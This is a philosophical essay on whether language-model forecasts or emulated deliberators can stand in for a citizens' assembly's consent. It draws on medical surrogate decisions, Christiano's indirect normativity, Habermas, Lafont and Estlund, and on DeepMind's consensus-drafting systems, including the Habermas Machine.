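How much sovereignty the government has overridden depends on whether the assembly was meant to decide or to advise. If the law required ministers to follow the assembly's vote, its 150 members held a power that the government has now used in their place. If the assembly was only going to give advice, the decision was always the government's, and the forecast supplies the advice instead. A defender of substitution can add that nearly everyone else in the country would have been absent from the assembly anyway. That is a fair objection to treating a minipublic's vote as the whole public's consent, but it doesn't show that a forecast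 is consent.

The forecast also predicts that 54 of the 150 members, or 36%, would oppose the tax even after hearing everything in its favour. Hypothetical consent cannot justify the tax to them because they would not consent. If the government had held a real vote, it could tell them that they had lost under a rule that counted everyone's vote equally, but with a forecast it can tell them only that they would have lost.

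Enoch's argument about politics is brief, and it relies heavily on how absurd it sounds to coerce people in the name of what they would accept. People can share a right to decide, as the four flatmates share their kitchen. The flatmate who painted it green ignored the others' share of that right, even if each of them could have been outvoted. The same point can be made against the objection that a national tax isn't much like salt because no single citizen has the last say on it and one vote hardly ever changes the result.

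There is some evidence that ordinary people separate the right to decide from the quality of the choice. The University of Oxford's *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a summary of a talk, reports that people considered consent valid as long as the person was capable of autonomous decisions, even if the decision was neither rational nor authentic. These findings support Enoch's emphasis on sovereignty only indirectly, because they concern consent that someone has actually given, and in medicine rather than politics.

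Someone who cares only that governments choose well doesn't need the forecast to count as consent. For them it is evidence that the tax is a good idea, and hypothetical consent can be evidence of this even if it never makes anything permissible. Enoch compares it to asking "What would Jesus do?", which a believer can use as a guide without thinking that Jesus's choice makes an action right.

People could also give actual consent to the use of a forecast. Enoch notes that someone who accepts an arbitrator's authority may give the arbitrator the power to impose duties on them. If citizens voted to let a model's predictions settle certain taxes, they would be exercising their sovereignty by handing over the decision. The government could then cite that vote, which would greatly weaken Dworkin's objection.

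### Deciding for patients who cannot answer

Hospitals already act on predictions of what people would choose. Dworkin himself accepts that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may rely on good evidence that he would consent to a transfusion. In Dworkin's view, the man loses nothing by not being consulted, because his will was inclined towards the transfusion at that time and in those circumstances. If the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor, the doctor still has a defence.

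Under the general rule, which doctors call substituted judgement, a surrogate, usually a close relative, should make the choice an incapacitated patient would have made. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), this rule is the second step in an order of priority that still underlies the law in many Western countries. The first is to follow an advance directive, the patient's own wishes written down beforehand. The third, used when little is known of the patient's preferences, is for the surrogate to choose what is best for the patient. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

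Surrogates are not very good at predicting what treatment patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), which covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates' predictions were correct about 68% of the time.

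In these studies, surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law assigned, and talking about treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports similar findings from later research. Discussions between patients and surrogates appear to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, but do not clearly make their answers more accurate.

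Surrogates may partly be reporting their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imagined end-of-life decisions for themselves and predict their partners' decisions. Participants tended to predict that their partners would decide much as they themselves had. Some surrogates aren't mainly trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

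Shalowitz and colleagues therefore asked whether statistics could predict a patient's wishes as well as the surrogates who knew the patient best. They built a simple rule from surveys of the American public, with no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two methods, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both did well partly because these scenarios seem to have been easier than the rest.

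Shalowitz and colleagues considered several ways to use a more refined predictor. Doctors could show its prediction to surrogates, who would still decide, which resembles the advisory view. Doctors could also follow the prediction instead of asking surrogates to decide, as the substitution view would allow. Or people could state in an advance directive, while still competent, whether they wanted a predictor or a person to choose for them, which is the authorisation view applied to medicine.

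A rule based on other people's preferences is open to objection even when it gives the right result. If 90% of people like a patient would refuse antibiotics, she probably would too, but the figure isn't based on her own beliefs or her reasons for refusing. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model trained on material about one patient, including the patient's own writing. On Enoch's account this is an improvement, because non-alienation depends on a person's own commitments. Critics can still reply that a prediction drawn from a patient's writing is not a choice the patient has made.

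Relatives may also have a claim to take part that doesn't depend on how well they predict the patient's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether patients care more about which treatment they receive or about who chooses it. The few studies of surrogates they found did not show whether making these decisions helps or burdens a family overall.

None of this gives doctors a reason to predict the wishes of a patient who is awake and competent. They ask her, however accurately her husband or a computer could predict her answer. If she is unconscious but will wake before the treatment becomes urgent, they should wait. The 150 citizens could all speak for themselves, and the government had planned to ask them. Relying on a prediction instead is like keeping a patient sedated because her doctors think they already know what she will say.

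The comparison with medical surrogates works better when there is no time to ask people, as with the chatbot questions that Leike thought needed provisional answers within minutes, or when people cannot be asked at all, as with future generations. But a surrogate's authority normally ends when the patient recovers. By the same reasoning, a government that acts on a forecast in an emergency should let people confirm or reverse the decision once they can.

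The accuracy figures also have a limitation that political forecasts could avoid. Nobody can find out what an unconscious patient wants, so researchers compare a surrogate's prediction with what the patient said they would want in an imagined illness. Both answers are hypothetical, whereas a government can compare a forecast with the decision of a real assembly.

### When a copy agrees

An emulation complicates Dworkin's objection, because the copy of a person may itself have deliberated and agreed. It would no longer be obvious that there was "no contract at all", but it would be unclear whose contract it was.

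Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to work out the right values instead of a list of values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version centred on brain emulation. As a later blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), describes it, designers write down a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is to promote whatever values that brain settles on.

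The designers don't have to run this simulation. They only have to define its output, as a mathematician can define a number as "the count of primes below some enormous limit" without being able to calculate it. The AI would then have to estimate what the brain would conclude. This approach was attractive because people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophical questions to someone with more time. Christiano did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

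The blog post is more critical. Its author is less charitable and thinks less well when hungry, so perhaps the model should leave hunger out, but the ability to suffer hunger may also be part of what makes people care about others. Any decision about what to include could affect the conclusions the brain reaches over hundreds of years. The post also objects to putting one "philosopher-sovereign" in charge of everyone's values, and prefers Yudkowsky's plan to extrapolate from all of humanity. This second objection is decisive on the question of consent, because even if the emulated person's agreement bound the original, it could not bind anyone else. But Christiano was specifying a goal, and did not claim that humanity had consented to it.

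In an easier case, a copy speaks only for the person it came from. Ana has her brain scanned on Monday. Her copy deliberates about whether to give half of Ana's savings to charity, and agrees to do so. On Tuesday the charity asks Ana for the money. The charity could argue that the copy is Ana, because it has her memories, character and way of thinking, so she has already said yes.

But by Tuesday there are two deliberators with different thoughts, and only one of them has said yes. Each has a good claim to be continuous with the woman who walked into the scanner on Monday, which gives each some connection to her earlier promises. It doesn't make either responsible for promises the other made later. If Ana had agreed to something on Tuesday without the copy's knowledge, it would be equally strange to hold the copy to it.

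The longer a simulated copy of Ana deliberates, the more reason there is to think its conclusion is wise, but the less reason there is to treat that conclusion as hers. After an hour, the copy will still closely resemble Ana but may not have reached a better judgement than she would. After two hundred years, it may have considered every argument but lost most of the convictions that made it a good representative of her.

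In a footnote, Enoch describes a smaller version of this problem, which he credits to Sarah Moss. An unconscious Christian Scientist would have lost his faith if he had been awake, and would then have accepted a blood transfusion. Enoch isn't sure what to think of this case. An emulation makes it more vivid, because a copy could reason its way out of the faith over a century while the patient in the bed still holds it. Acting on the copy's consent would override the patient's present commitments, so it doesn't clearly secure even non-alienation.

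Actual deliberation changes people too, and they are still considered bound by their votes. But they cast those votes themselves, after the change, and can remember what persuaded them. Ana's copy could explain its reasons to her. If they convinced her, she could agree for herself, and the charity would no longer need the copy's agreement.

Ana could also authorise the copy before the scan by promising to accept its decision about the savings. Her promise would then support the charity's claim, much as agreeing to arbitration supports the claim of whoever wins. How far it bound her would depend on its terms. A promise to accept one decision after a day's thought doesn't obviously cover whatever the copy believes after two centuries, and Ana might have kept the right to withdraw. The same issues arise today with AI agents that people authorise to speak for them.

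Prior authorisation raises another problem if the copy has experiences. It remembers making the promise, but it may not have expected to be the one who spends two hundred years in a simulated study. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues only that some possible AIs would deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings. Readers who think that beings living entirely in simulated worlds don't differ from humans in any relevant way can extend the argument to them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration.

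Bostrom had already raised this concern in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI might do to conscious beings inside its own simulations. Anders Sandberg has argued that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. On that principle, a government that planned to emulate 150 citizens for six weekends and then delete them should assume that doing so might seriously harm them.

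This is a problem for anyone who wants to use emulations as substitutes. If an emulation is not a person, its agreement is only a very detailed forecast, and Dworkin's objection applies. If it is a person, its agreement is real, but apparently someone other than the original made it. A defender could argue that the original and the copy are one person living two lives, though it is hard to see how that person could have both agreed to give the money and not agreed. Christiano's scheme might avoid creating a person, since the AI only has to estimate the brain's conclusion. But nobody knows how detailed such an estimate could become before it amounted to running the emulation.

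If emulated deliberators are persons, they might also deserve a vote. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have pointed out that this would be hard to reconcile with existing democratic rules, because digital minds could be copied quickly and in large numbers. A faction could win an election by duplicating its supporters. Simulation would also be less appealing as a cheap alternative to meeting. Leike's estimate of a dollar for tens of hours of discussion covers the cost of producing text, but not the possibility that participants might object to being switched off.

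## Why it may matter that people reason and decide together

The woman who refused to pay the tax might drop her complaint about consent. Few laws have the consent of everyone who must obey them, and she already pays other taxes she has always opposed. She could still object that nobody answered her arguments, or that the people running the model had power over the result that she and her neighbours lacked. The participation view includes several arguments of this kind, and each has to hold even if the forecast is right.

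### Reasoning with people and reasoning for them

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that people find out which norms are valid by giving one another reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the later form of his discourse principle, that a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Under the rules of this discourse, anyone able to speak and act may join in, introduce or question any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. For moral norms he adds a stricter test, that everyone concerned could freely accept how general obedience to the norm would affect each person's interests and values.

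Immanuel Kant asked each person to consider whether she could will her own maxim as a universal law. Habermas calls this test monological because she can apply it alone. He wants a dialogical test, in which she submits the maxim to everyone else. His objection to Rawls is similar, since a philosopher can adopt the original position without consulting anyone. Habermas criticises Rawls for designing the norms of a just society "on the drafting table" and then checking real societies against them, whereas he thinks criticising a society is a job for its citizens.

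A simulated assembly seems to be another way of drafting decisions for people without their participation. The transcript may contain 150 speakers, but one system writes everything they say, and no citizen can interrupt to say that it has misunderstood her. Habermas argued in 1983 that taking part in deliberation is a person's best protection against others distorting her interests.

But his principle asks only what people could agree to. Habermas (1998) likewise writes of norms that "could meet with the agreement of all those concerned". Whether a norm could win agreement is something a forecast might reveal, and a perfect forecast distorts nobody's interests. (Strictly, neither the assembly nor the forecast passes his test, because 54 members disagree.)

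The philosopher Christopher McMahon thinks Habermas's idea of dialogue is ambiguous. Dialogue may only require that people independently reach the same judgement that a norm suits everyone. A good enough model could predict those judgements one at a time. Or dialogue may require a joint judgement that nobody can reach alone. McMahon considers this second reading incoherent, because each participant would have to wait for all the others to judge and would have no reason to judge from her own perspective.

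Habermas must also let people speak for those who are absent. No meeting could include everyone a norm affects, some of whom have not been born, so the people present have to imagine what the others would say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this leaves almost no difference between a real conversation and one careful person's reflection, and that Habermas can't claim the conversation is the better guide to valid norms.

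This is a good reply to Habermas's theory of how people come to know what is right, but a weaker one to his account of democracy, in which the public's arguments reach parliament and citizens accept the resulting laws because of the reasons behind them. A government that enacts a forecast skips this process and gives citizens a law based on reasons that a machine has attributed to some of them. Publishing the predicted report would let people argue about those reasons, but only after the government had decided.

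### Deferring to people who may not share one's values

Cristina Lafont's objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) concerns everyone who did not take part in the deliberation. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy* summarises the book as rejecting proposals that require citizens to defer blindly to majorities, experts or randomly selected groups. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, Lafont (2020) writes that a person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made had she thought about it with the relevant information. One example is a voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin.

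A person who knows nothing about pensions does not defer blindly, in this sense, to a politician if she has reason to think he shares her aims. But she may defer blindly to an expert she chose carefully because he is usually right, since the right answer could conflict with her values. Her deference is still blind if she consents to it. Lafont compares this to authorising a dictator. Citizens who did so would not be living in a democracy, even if they could later withdraw the authority.

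Minipublics fail Lafont's test whenever their members disagree. They resemble the public, so they disagree as the public does, and a citizen outside the minipublic has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does. Lafont also thinks that citizens have to change one another's minds, and that a few people cannot do this for everyone else.

A simulation of the same 150 people makes this problem worse. The woman still doesn't know whether the 96 share her values, and now she must also trust whoever tells her that the model is accurate. Even if the forecast is right, as the perfect forecast case assumes, she may have no way to tell. After a real assembly, she could at least question the members.

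A different simulation might do better than a minipublic by Lafont's own definition. Suppose a model predicts what every adult in the country would conclude with good information, and the government follows the majority of those predictions. Lafont discusses Robert Goodin's example of a citizen who defers to majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, it gets her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this deference is not blind. The same reasoning seems to apply to deferring to the majority of accurate predictions, one of which is about the citizen herself.

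Lafont can reply that avoiding blind deference is not enough. *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020) describes avoiding such deference as a minimal, necessary condition for democratic self-government. Her example of gene editing suggests what else she thinks is needed. Suppose a majority legalises editing human embryos, and a citizen accepts the decision because the majority is probably right. She doesn't yet know whether editing is permissible because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, so she can't tell which of her other beliefs need to change. Lafont says nobody else can work this out for her. A forecast could describe how the citizen would revise her beliefs, but she would not have revised them yet.

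Elected government doesn't meet this demanding standard either. Representatives make nearly every decision without consulting most voters, and few people have thought through the reasons for most of the laws they live under. Lafont accepts delegation to representatives because voters choose them with at least a weak expectation that they will decide as the voters would.

Defenders of simulation could try adding an elected check. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests this for legislatures chosen by lot. If an elected house also had to consider their bills, the public could scrutinise them and would not be deferring blindly. Parliament could debate a simulated assembly's proposals in the same way. That would answer much of Lafont's objection, but elected people would now be making the decision, so the simulation would no longer replace them.

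### Who runs the model

Enoch's dictator still ruled over people, however well his laws suited them. Several philosophers base their case for democracy on the idea that nobody should have such a ruler.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people's judgements tend to be biased towards their own interests and experience, so if some people decide for everyone, the rest have good reason to fear that their interests will count for less. He thinks an equal say lets everyone see that society treats them as equals. Jeremy Waldron points out that people disagree in good faith, even about justice and rights, and thinks majority voting respects them because it counts everyone's view equally. Niko Kolodny is mainly concerned about social hierarchy, and argues that an equal opportunity to influence decisions prevents some people from standing above others.

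*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024), a later version of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, draws on this tradition. Some people will always hold offices that give them power over others, but democratic procedures affirm everyone's equal standing by subjecting that power to a process in which all citizens have an equal right to contribute.

Somebody has to choose the model for a simulated assembly, write the personas, word the question and decide when the discussion stops. These choices can settle a close vote. If support for a tax is 52% after three rounds of debate and 49% after four, whoever chose the number of rounds has decided whether the tax passes.

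Perfect accuracy would remove some of this discretion, because the model would have to reproduce the assembly exactly as planned, but it would also let a government choose between assemblies. If only 45% of the country would support the tax after deliberating, and members vote independently, a random assembly of 150 will still produce a majority for the tax about 9% of the time. A government can afford to convene real people only once, but if it could forecast 20 separate random draws, it would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one assembly that would approve the tax. It could then announce only that forecast, which would be perfectly accurate.

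The law could prevent this by requiring officials to draw the names in public before anyone runs the simulation, and by fixing the question and the length of the debate. The operator would then be more like an election clerk, who counts ballots under rules she cannot change and whom people do not usually see as ruling them. Running the simulator therefore looks like ruling to the extent that the operator can make choices that affect the outcome and that others cannot inspect or challenge.

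Like the operator of a simulation, the organisers of a real assembly choose the experts and set the agenda. But members of a real assembly can demand a different expert, complain to a newspaper or refuse to sign the final report. An accurate simulation would predict these objections, but only the operator would see them unless someone published the transcript.

Weinberg reports that a few private companies, mainly large AI laboratories and civic technology firms, control the infrastructure for AI-assisted deliberation. Public bodies routinely waive their rights to audit these systems or use those rights poorly, and no established international standard exists for certifying the systems. Lazar and Manuali point out that anyone can understand and check a majority vote, whereas the way a language model combines people's views is opaque and probably not reproducible. When the stakes are high,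 people also have a reason to manipulate the model with adversarial instructions. Better audits might solve some of these problems, and a model that always forecast the outcome of deliberation correctly would have to resist manipulation.

Legal scholars have a similar dispute about judges. Some have proposed using language models to find the "ordinary meaning" of a law. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen object that this replaces the judge's decision about what the law is with a prediction of many people's subjective judgements, including their biases (summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence*, 2025). Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates problems such as accuracy and transparency, which have imaginable solutions, from the "hard" problem of whether law made by AI can have the legitimacy of law made by people. A judge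 who adopts a prediction remains answerable for the judgment, as does a minister who enacts a forecast of what citizens would decide. But the minister can tell critics that he was only following the citizens, even though they took no part in the decision.

### Fair procedures and right answers

If the simulator ran under fixed public rules and nobody could tamper with it, citizens would have no power over one another, but also no say in decisions. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), raises a similar difficulty for theories that value democracy only for its fairness. Tossing a coin is fair, yet people don't want to settle serious political disputes that way. He concludes that they value democratic procedures partly because those procedures tend to lead to good decisions.

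In Estlund's theory, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a law has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance by standards acceptable to all reasonable points of view. The law still has authority when the procedure gets a decision wrong, just as a jailer should normally carry out a sentence even if he thinks the jury made a mistake.

This theory seems to favor the substitution view. A perfect forecast always gives the same answer as the assembly, so it is just as likely to be right. If the assembly's authority comes from its tendency to be right, it is hard to see why the forecast should have less authority.

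Estlund denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to command, because people can reasonably object to any particular choice of experts. He would probably reply that they might object to a choice of model or operator for similar reasons. The strength of this reply depends on how much suspicion is reasonable toward a system that has never made a mistake. After thousands of successful forecasts, anyone who refused to accept the next one would need a reason other than doubt about its accuracy.

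Jury trials suggest why actual deliberation may matter even when its result can be predicted. If the police had a perfect forecast that a jury would convict a man, most people would still want him to have a trial. They may simply distrust the police, in which case the example shows little about perfect forecasts. But they may also think he is entitled to answer the charges in front of people who can acquit him. If so, they already accept that a hearing has value apart from its outcome, though a citizen facing a new tax has a weaker claim to one than a defendant facing prison.

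Lafont rejects Estlund's starting point. In another of Goodin's examples, a citizen reads Estlund's book and defers to majorities because she thinks they are most likely to be right. Lafont says the citizen's deference is still blind, because correct decisions may conflict with her interests and values. On this view, a perfect forecast of the assembly could be as likely to be right as the assembly itself and still leave citizens without self-government.

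### What deliberating does to people

Deliberating can also change the people who do it. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues held a deliberative poll called America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. The participants discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in small moderated groups, and questioned experts. The researchers also surveyed a control group that did not attend.

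According to the researchers' 2021 paper, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Each party's supporters also rated the other party's supporters roughly 13 points more warmly on a 100-point scale. The share of participants who thought American democracy was working well rose from about 30% to about 60%. A follow-up paper, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), found that participants voted differently from the control group a year later, and attributed this to greater political engagement.

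The control group makes it unlikely that events in the news caused these changes, but the design cannot show which part of the weekend did. Reading the briefing materials might have mattered more than meeting opponents. In the South Korean nuclear poll, total support hardly moved during the discussion, which is consistent with that explanation. But reading alone seems less likely to explain the warmer feelings towards the other party.

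Such weekends might not have the same benefits if they were held separately while forecasts settled policy, as a defender of substitution might propose. The political theorist Jon Elster argued in 1986 that political participation educates people only as a by-product of trying to make a decision. If the government told the 150 citizens that the tax was already law and invited them to deliberate anyway for their own improvement, many would reasonably stay at home. America in One Room is a partial counterexample. Its participants had no power to decide anything, and their attitudes still changed. They may have taken the weekend seriously because the questions were still open and politicians might listen.

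Lazar and Manuali think some of what participants gain is valuable in itself. Their six democratic values are equality, authorisation, participation, conciliation, transformation and collective intelligence. They treat the first three as valuable apart from their results. Participation, for example, lets people exercise civic virtue, which is part of what makes a life go well. Transformation means changing one's political preferences through contact with other people. They class it as an instrumental value, but they also say that coming to see an issue from an opponent's point of view is valuable in itself.

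This is why they oppose automating those parts of democracy, at least while societies have large inequalities and deep disagreements. Their argument would hold even if the model were accurate, and they grant that AI agents might represent voters' preferences more faithfully than politicians do. A model could also update its predictions over several rounds of debate, so that it no longer treated preferences as static. But the voters would still not have met anyone they disagreed with, and they cannot develop civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine.

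This argument is hard to use against the perfect forecast because an assembly involves so few people. In a country of 50 million, the cancelled assembly would have given three people in every million the chance to exercise civic virtue. If participation is so valuable, the much larger loss is that everyone else never had the chance, and holding the assembly would barely reduce that loss. The argument is therefore more persuasive against replacing elections and public debate than against replacing one minipublic.

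Lazar and Manuali are themselves cautious about organised deliberation. They observe that experiments with language models put people in a position like a jury's, calmly discussing questions that mostly do not affect them. Almost any democratic method might look good under those conditions. America in One Room dealt with questions that affect people directly, but it also sheltered participants from much of the pressure of ordinary politics.

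### Accepting defeat

The 54 citizens who would have voted against the tax have a particular reason to want a meeting. If 22 of the 96 supporters had changed their minds, the assembly would have rejected it. Lazar and Manuali argue that someone who has seen a majority vote go against her has a strong, though not decisive, reason to accept the outcome. She has less reason if she is always in the minority. They doubt that people who disagree with a language model's decision could reasonably be expected to accept it, because nobody can show them how the model reached it.

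If the forecast is perfect, the 54 could not have persuaded those 22 people. If the 54 knew this for certain, part of their grievance would disappear. But they probably would not know it, and a government that needs people to comply has to care about what they believe. This loss therefore depends on how much the public trusts the model, and might shrink as the model's record of successful forecasts grows.

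Most people who have to accept an assembly's decision were never members of it. Lafont discusses a survey study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, who found that people were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's outcome when they saw its participants as like them. This held even after the researchers accounted for whether respondents liked the outcome. Respondents also wanted the assembly to include people from the opposing camp. Lafont objects that "like them" is vague, since it could mean ordinary people as opposed to politicians, or people who share a trait that matters to the issue. The study doesn't show whether anyone would see a persona with their age, sex and opinions as like them in either sense.

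### Talking to a machine

In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, a workshop draft, the political theorist Lowry Pressly (2026) argues that a publicly owned chatbot could not be a full partner in democratic deliberation, even if it deliberated at least as well as people do. Citizens discuss laws that will bind all of them, but nobody can punish a chatbot for breaking the law, although its owner can modify or delete it. A user can also close the chatbot whenever she likes, but she has to go on living alongside her fellow citizens. Giving the chatbot an invented history and personality would not change any of this.

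Pressly writes about conversations between people and machines, so his argument needs adapting to a simulated assembly, where personas talk only to each other. The personas won't pay the tax or have to live with the people they outvote. A defender of substitution can answer that they are instruments for finding out what real taxpayers would say, not partners in anything. This answer works if finding that out is the whole purpose of deliberation, but Pressly denies that it is. He thinks even a discussion that fails to reach agreement can teach people that they share a society and must put up with one another.

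Pressly also worries that citizens who practise with a chatbot, which is patient, well informed and hard to offend, may become less tolerant of slow, stubborn or rude people. They may also get worse at judging arguments for themselves. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. Essay writing differs from political argument, though, and Pressly says the harms are unlikely to be catastrophic. He also admits that some people come away from real political arguments disgusted with their fellow citizens. With simulated assemblies, the more direct danger is that citizens would lack practice, since most would not use the simulator at all.

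### Questions that no assembly will discuss

Many decisions will never get an actual deliberation. For the chatbot questions Leike had in mind, the participation view gives little reason to prefer having a company employee decide over using a simulated minipublic. The employee doesn't hear the public's arguments either, and users have no more control over the employee than over a model. Lazar and Manuali also say that equality and authorisation matter much less for a chatbot's conversational norms than for the coercive power of the state.

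Which questions go without deliberation is partly a political choice. Once cheap forecasts are available, a government may say it cannot afford six weekends of deliberation on a question it would previously have funded. Citizens who want simulations used only for neglected questions therefore need some say over which questions count as neglected. If the people who run the simulator decide this, they can remove a subject from public deliberation by listing it as neglected, without having to forecast anything.

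## Language models that draft consensus statements

Systems that draft consensus statements use models to write the drafts and predict each person's reaction, but they still need people to write opinions and judge the resulting statements. Google DeepMind built the two systems discussed here and published tests of them in 2022 and 2024. Both used Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that is now several generations old, so the test results provide little evidence of how well a current model would draft. They are more useful for showing how much of a deliberation researchers left to model predictions while people were still taking part.

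### Writing the report of a debate that nobody held

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in 746 groups. Roughly half supplied data for training the system and the rest tested it. The researchers wrote 152 questions, such as whether to cut the subsidy to the BBC, and used them to prompt Chinchilla for 3,500 more. After removing repeats and any question likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers, they had 2,922.

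After the members of a group typed their opinions, Chinchilla drafted the statements. Its prompt described a citizens' jury that had to reach consensus opinions, gave the question and the members' paragraphs, and ended with the words "After a good debate, the citizen's jury came to the following consensus view". Chinchilla then continued the text. The members had not debated, so even the drafting step was a small simulation, in which the model wrote the conclusion of an imagined debate.

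The researchers improved the drafts by training Chinchilla further on statements that participants had rated as well written. They trained the reward model separately, on pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently. It learned to predict which of two statements a person would prefer, given the question and that person's paragraph.

One group of four considered whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban, and the fourth wanted to ban smoking everywhere. The system's statement supported a ban in public places but described the home as a private space where people should decide for themselves. The first three members agreed with the statement, and the fourth somewhat disagreed. The statement matched the majority's view on the question the group was asked, and the fourth member's view only on public places.

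### Turning individual scores into a group choice

Bakker and colleagues took their rule for combining the members' predicted scores from welfare economics, where such a formula is called a social welfare function:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people, and u₁ to uₙ are their predicted levels of agreement with a draft. α, which is zero or more, sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. Low scores matter more as α rises, and as α approaches infinity only the lowest score matters. The formula is undefined when α is exactly 1, so the researchers then use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores.

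Suppose three people are discussing speed limits and the system has two drafts. Draft A would keep the current limits and enforce them strictly, and the reward model predicts scores of 7, 6 and 2. Draft B would lower the limits only near schools, and the model predicts scores of 5, 4 and 4.

| Rule | Draft A | Draft B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | (7 + 6 + 2) / 3 = 5.00 | (5 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4.33 | A |
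| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.38 | 4.31 | A |
| α = 2 | 3.71 | 4.29 | B |
| Worst-off (α = infinity) | 2 | 4 | B |

The average selects A, which two people like and one dislikes, while the worst-off rule selects B, which nobody likes or dislikes much. Whoever sets α therefore decides whether the group's statement can be one that a member dislikes.

The choice of rule for selecting statements made no reliable difference in the experiment, although it looks morally important. The researchers selected statements using the average, the geometric mean and the worst-off rule, and asked people to rate them. No rule's statements did better than the others' by that rule's own standard. In the only difference that was unlikely to be due to chance, the statements selected by the average did better with the least satisfied members than those selected to please them.

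One likely reason is that the system had 16 drafts to choose from. If the reward model predicts scores of 6, 6 and 5 for a third draft, that draft beats both A and B under every rule. The predictions may also have been too rough to separate the best few drafts. Many of the groups also disagreed little to begin with, and only about half of the questions in the main test split a group at all. The result is therefore weak evidence about deeply divided groups, for whom there may be no draft that suits everyone.

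The formula also treats one person's rating of 6 as equal to another's. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay by several of the same researchers, calls this assumption questionable and warns that it may benefit people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a draft.

### What the forecast added

Participants preferred the system's statements to those Chinchilla produced from a prompt alone more than 70% of the time. They also preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics absent from the training data. This second comparison favours the system, because participants wrote their opinions to explain their own views, without trying to persuade anyone.

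A better measure of the forecast's contribution is how often it helped divided groups agree. On questions that split a group, the full system wrote a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of cases, compared with 31.9% for the same drafting model without the reward model. Predicting people's reactions and choosing statements accordingly therefore added about nine percentage points, but in most cases at least one member still did not agree.

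Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the statements depended on what the members wrote, since a smooth, agreeable text might please anyone. For some drafts they secretly left out one or two members' opinions, then compared the ratings. The excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, but they thought the statements were just as well written. So a member's opinion did affect how well the statement suited her, but half a point is not a large difference. It suggests that the system could come fairly close to satisfying people whose opinions it had not been given, which could encourage those who think simulated deliberation can replace actual deliberation.

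### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the successor to this system in the journal *Science*, with tests on 5,734 participants. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, on the grounds that he expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Each round has five steps:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, has five minutes to write an opinion in private.
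2. The machine returns several statements, which the members rate and rank.
3. The statement with the best combined ranking goes back to the members, who each write a criticism of it in private.
4. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rate and rank those.
5. The members choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the statements.

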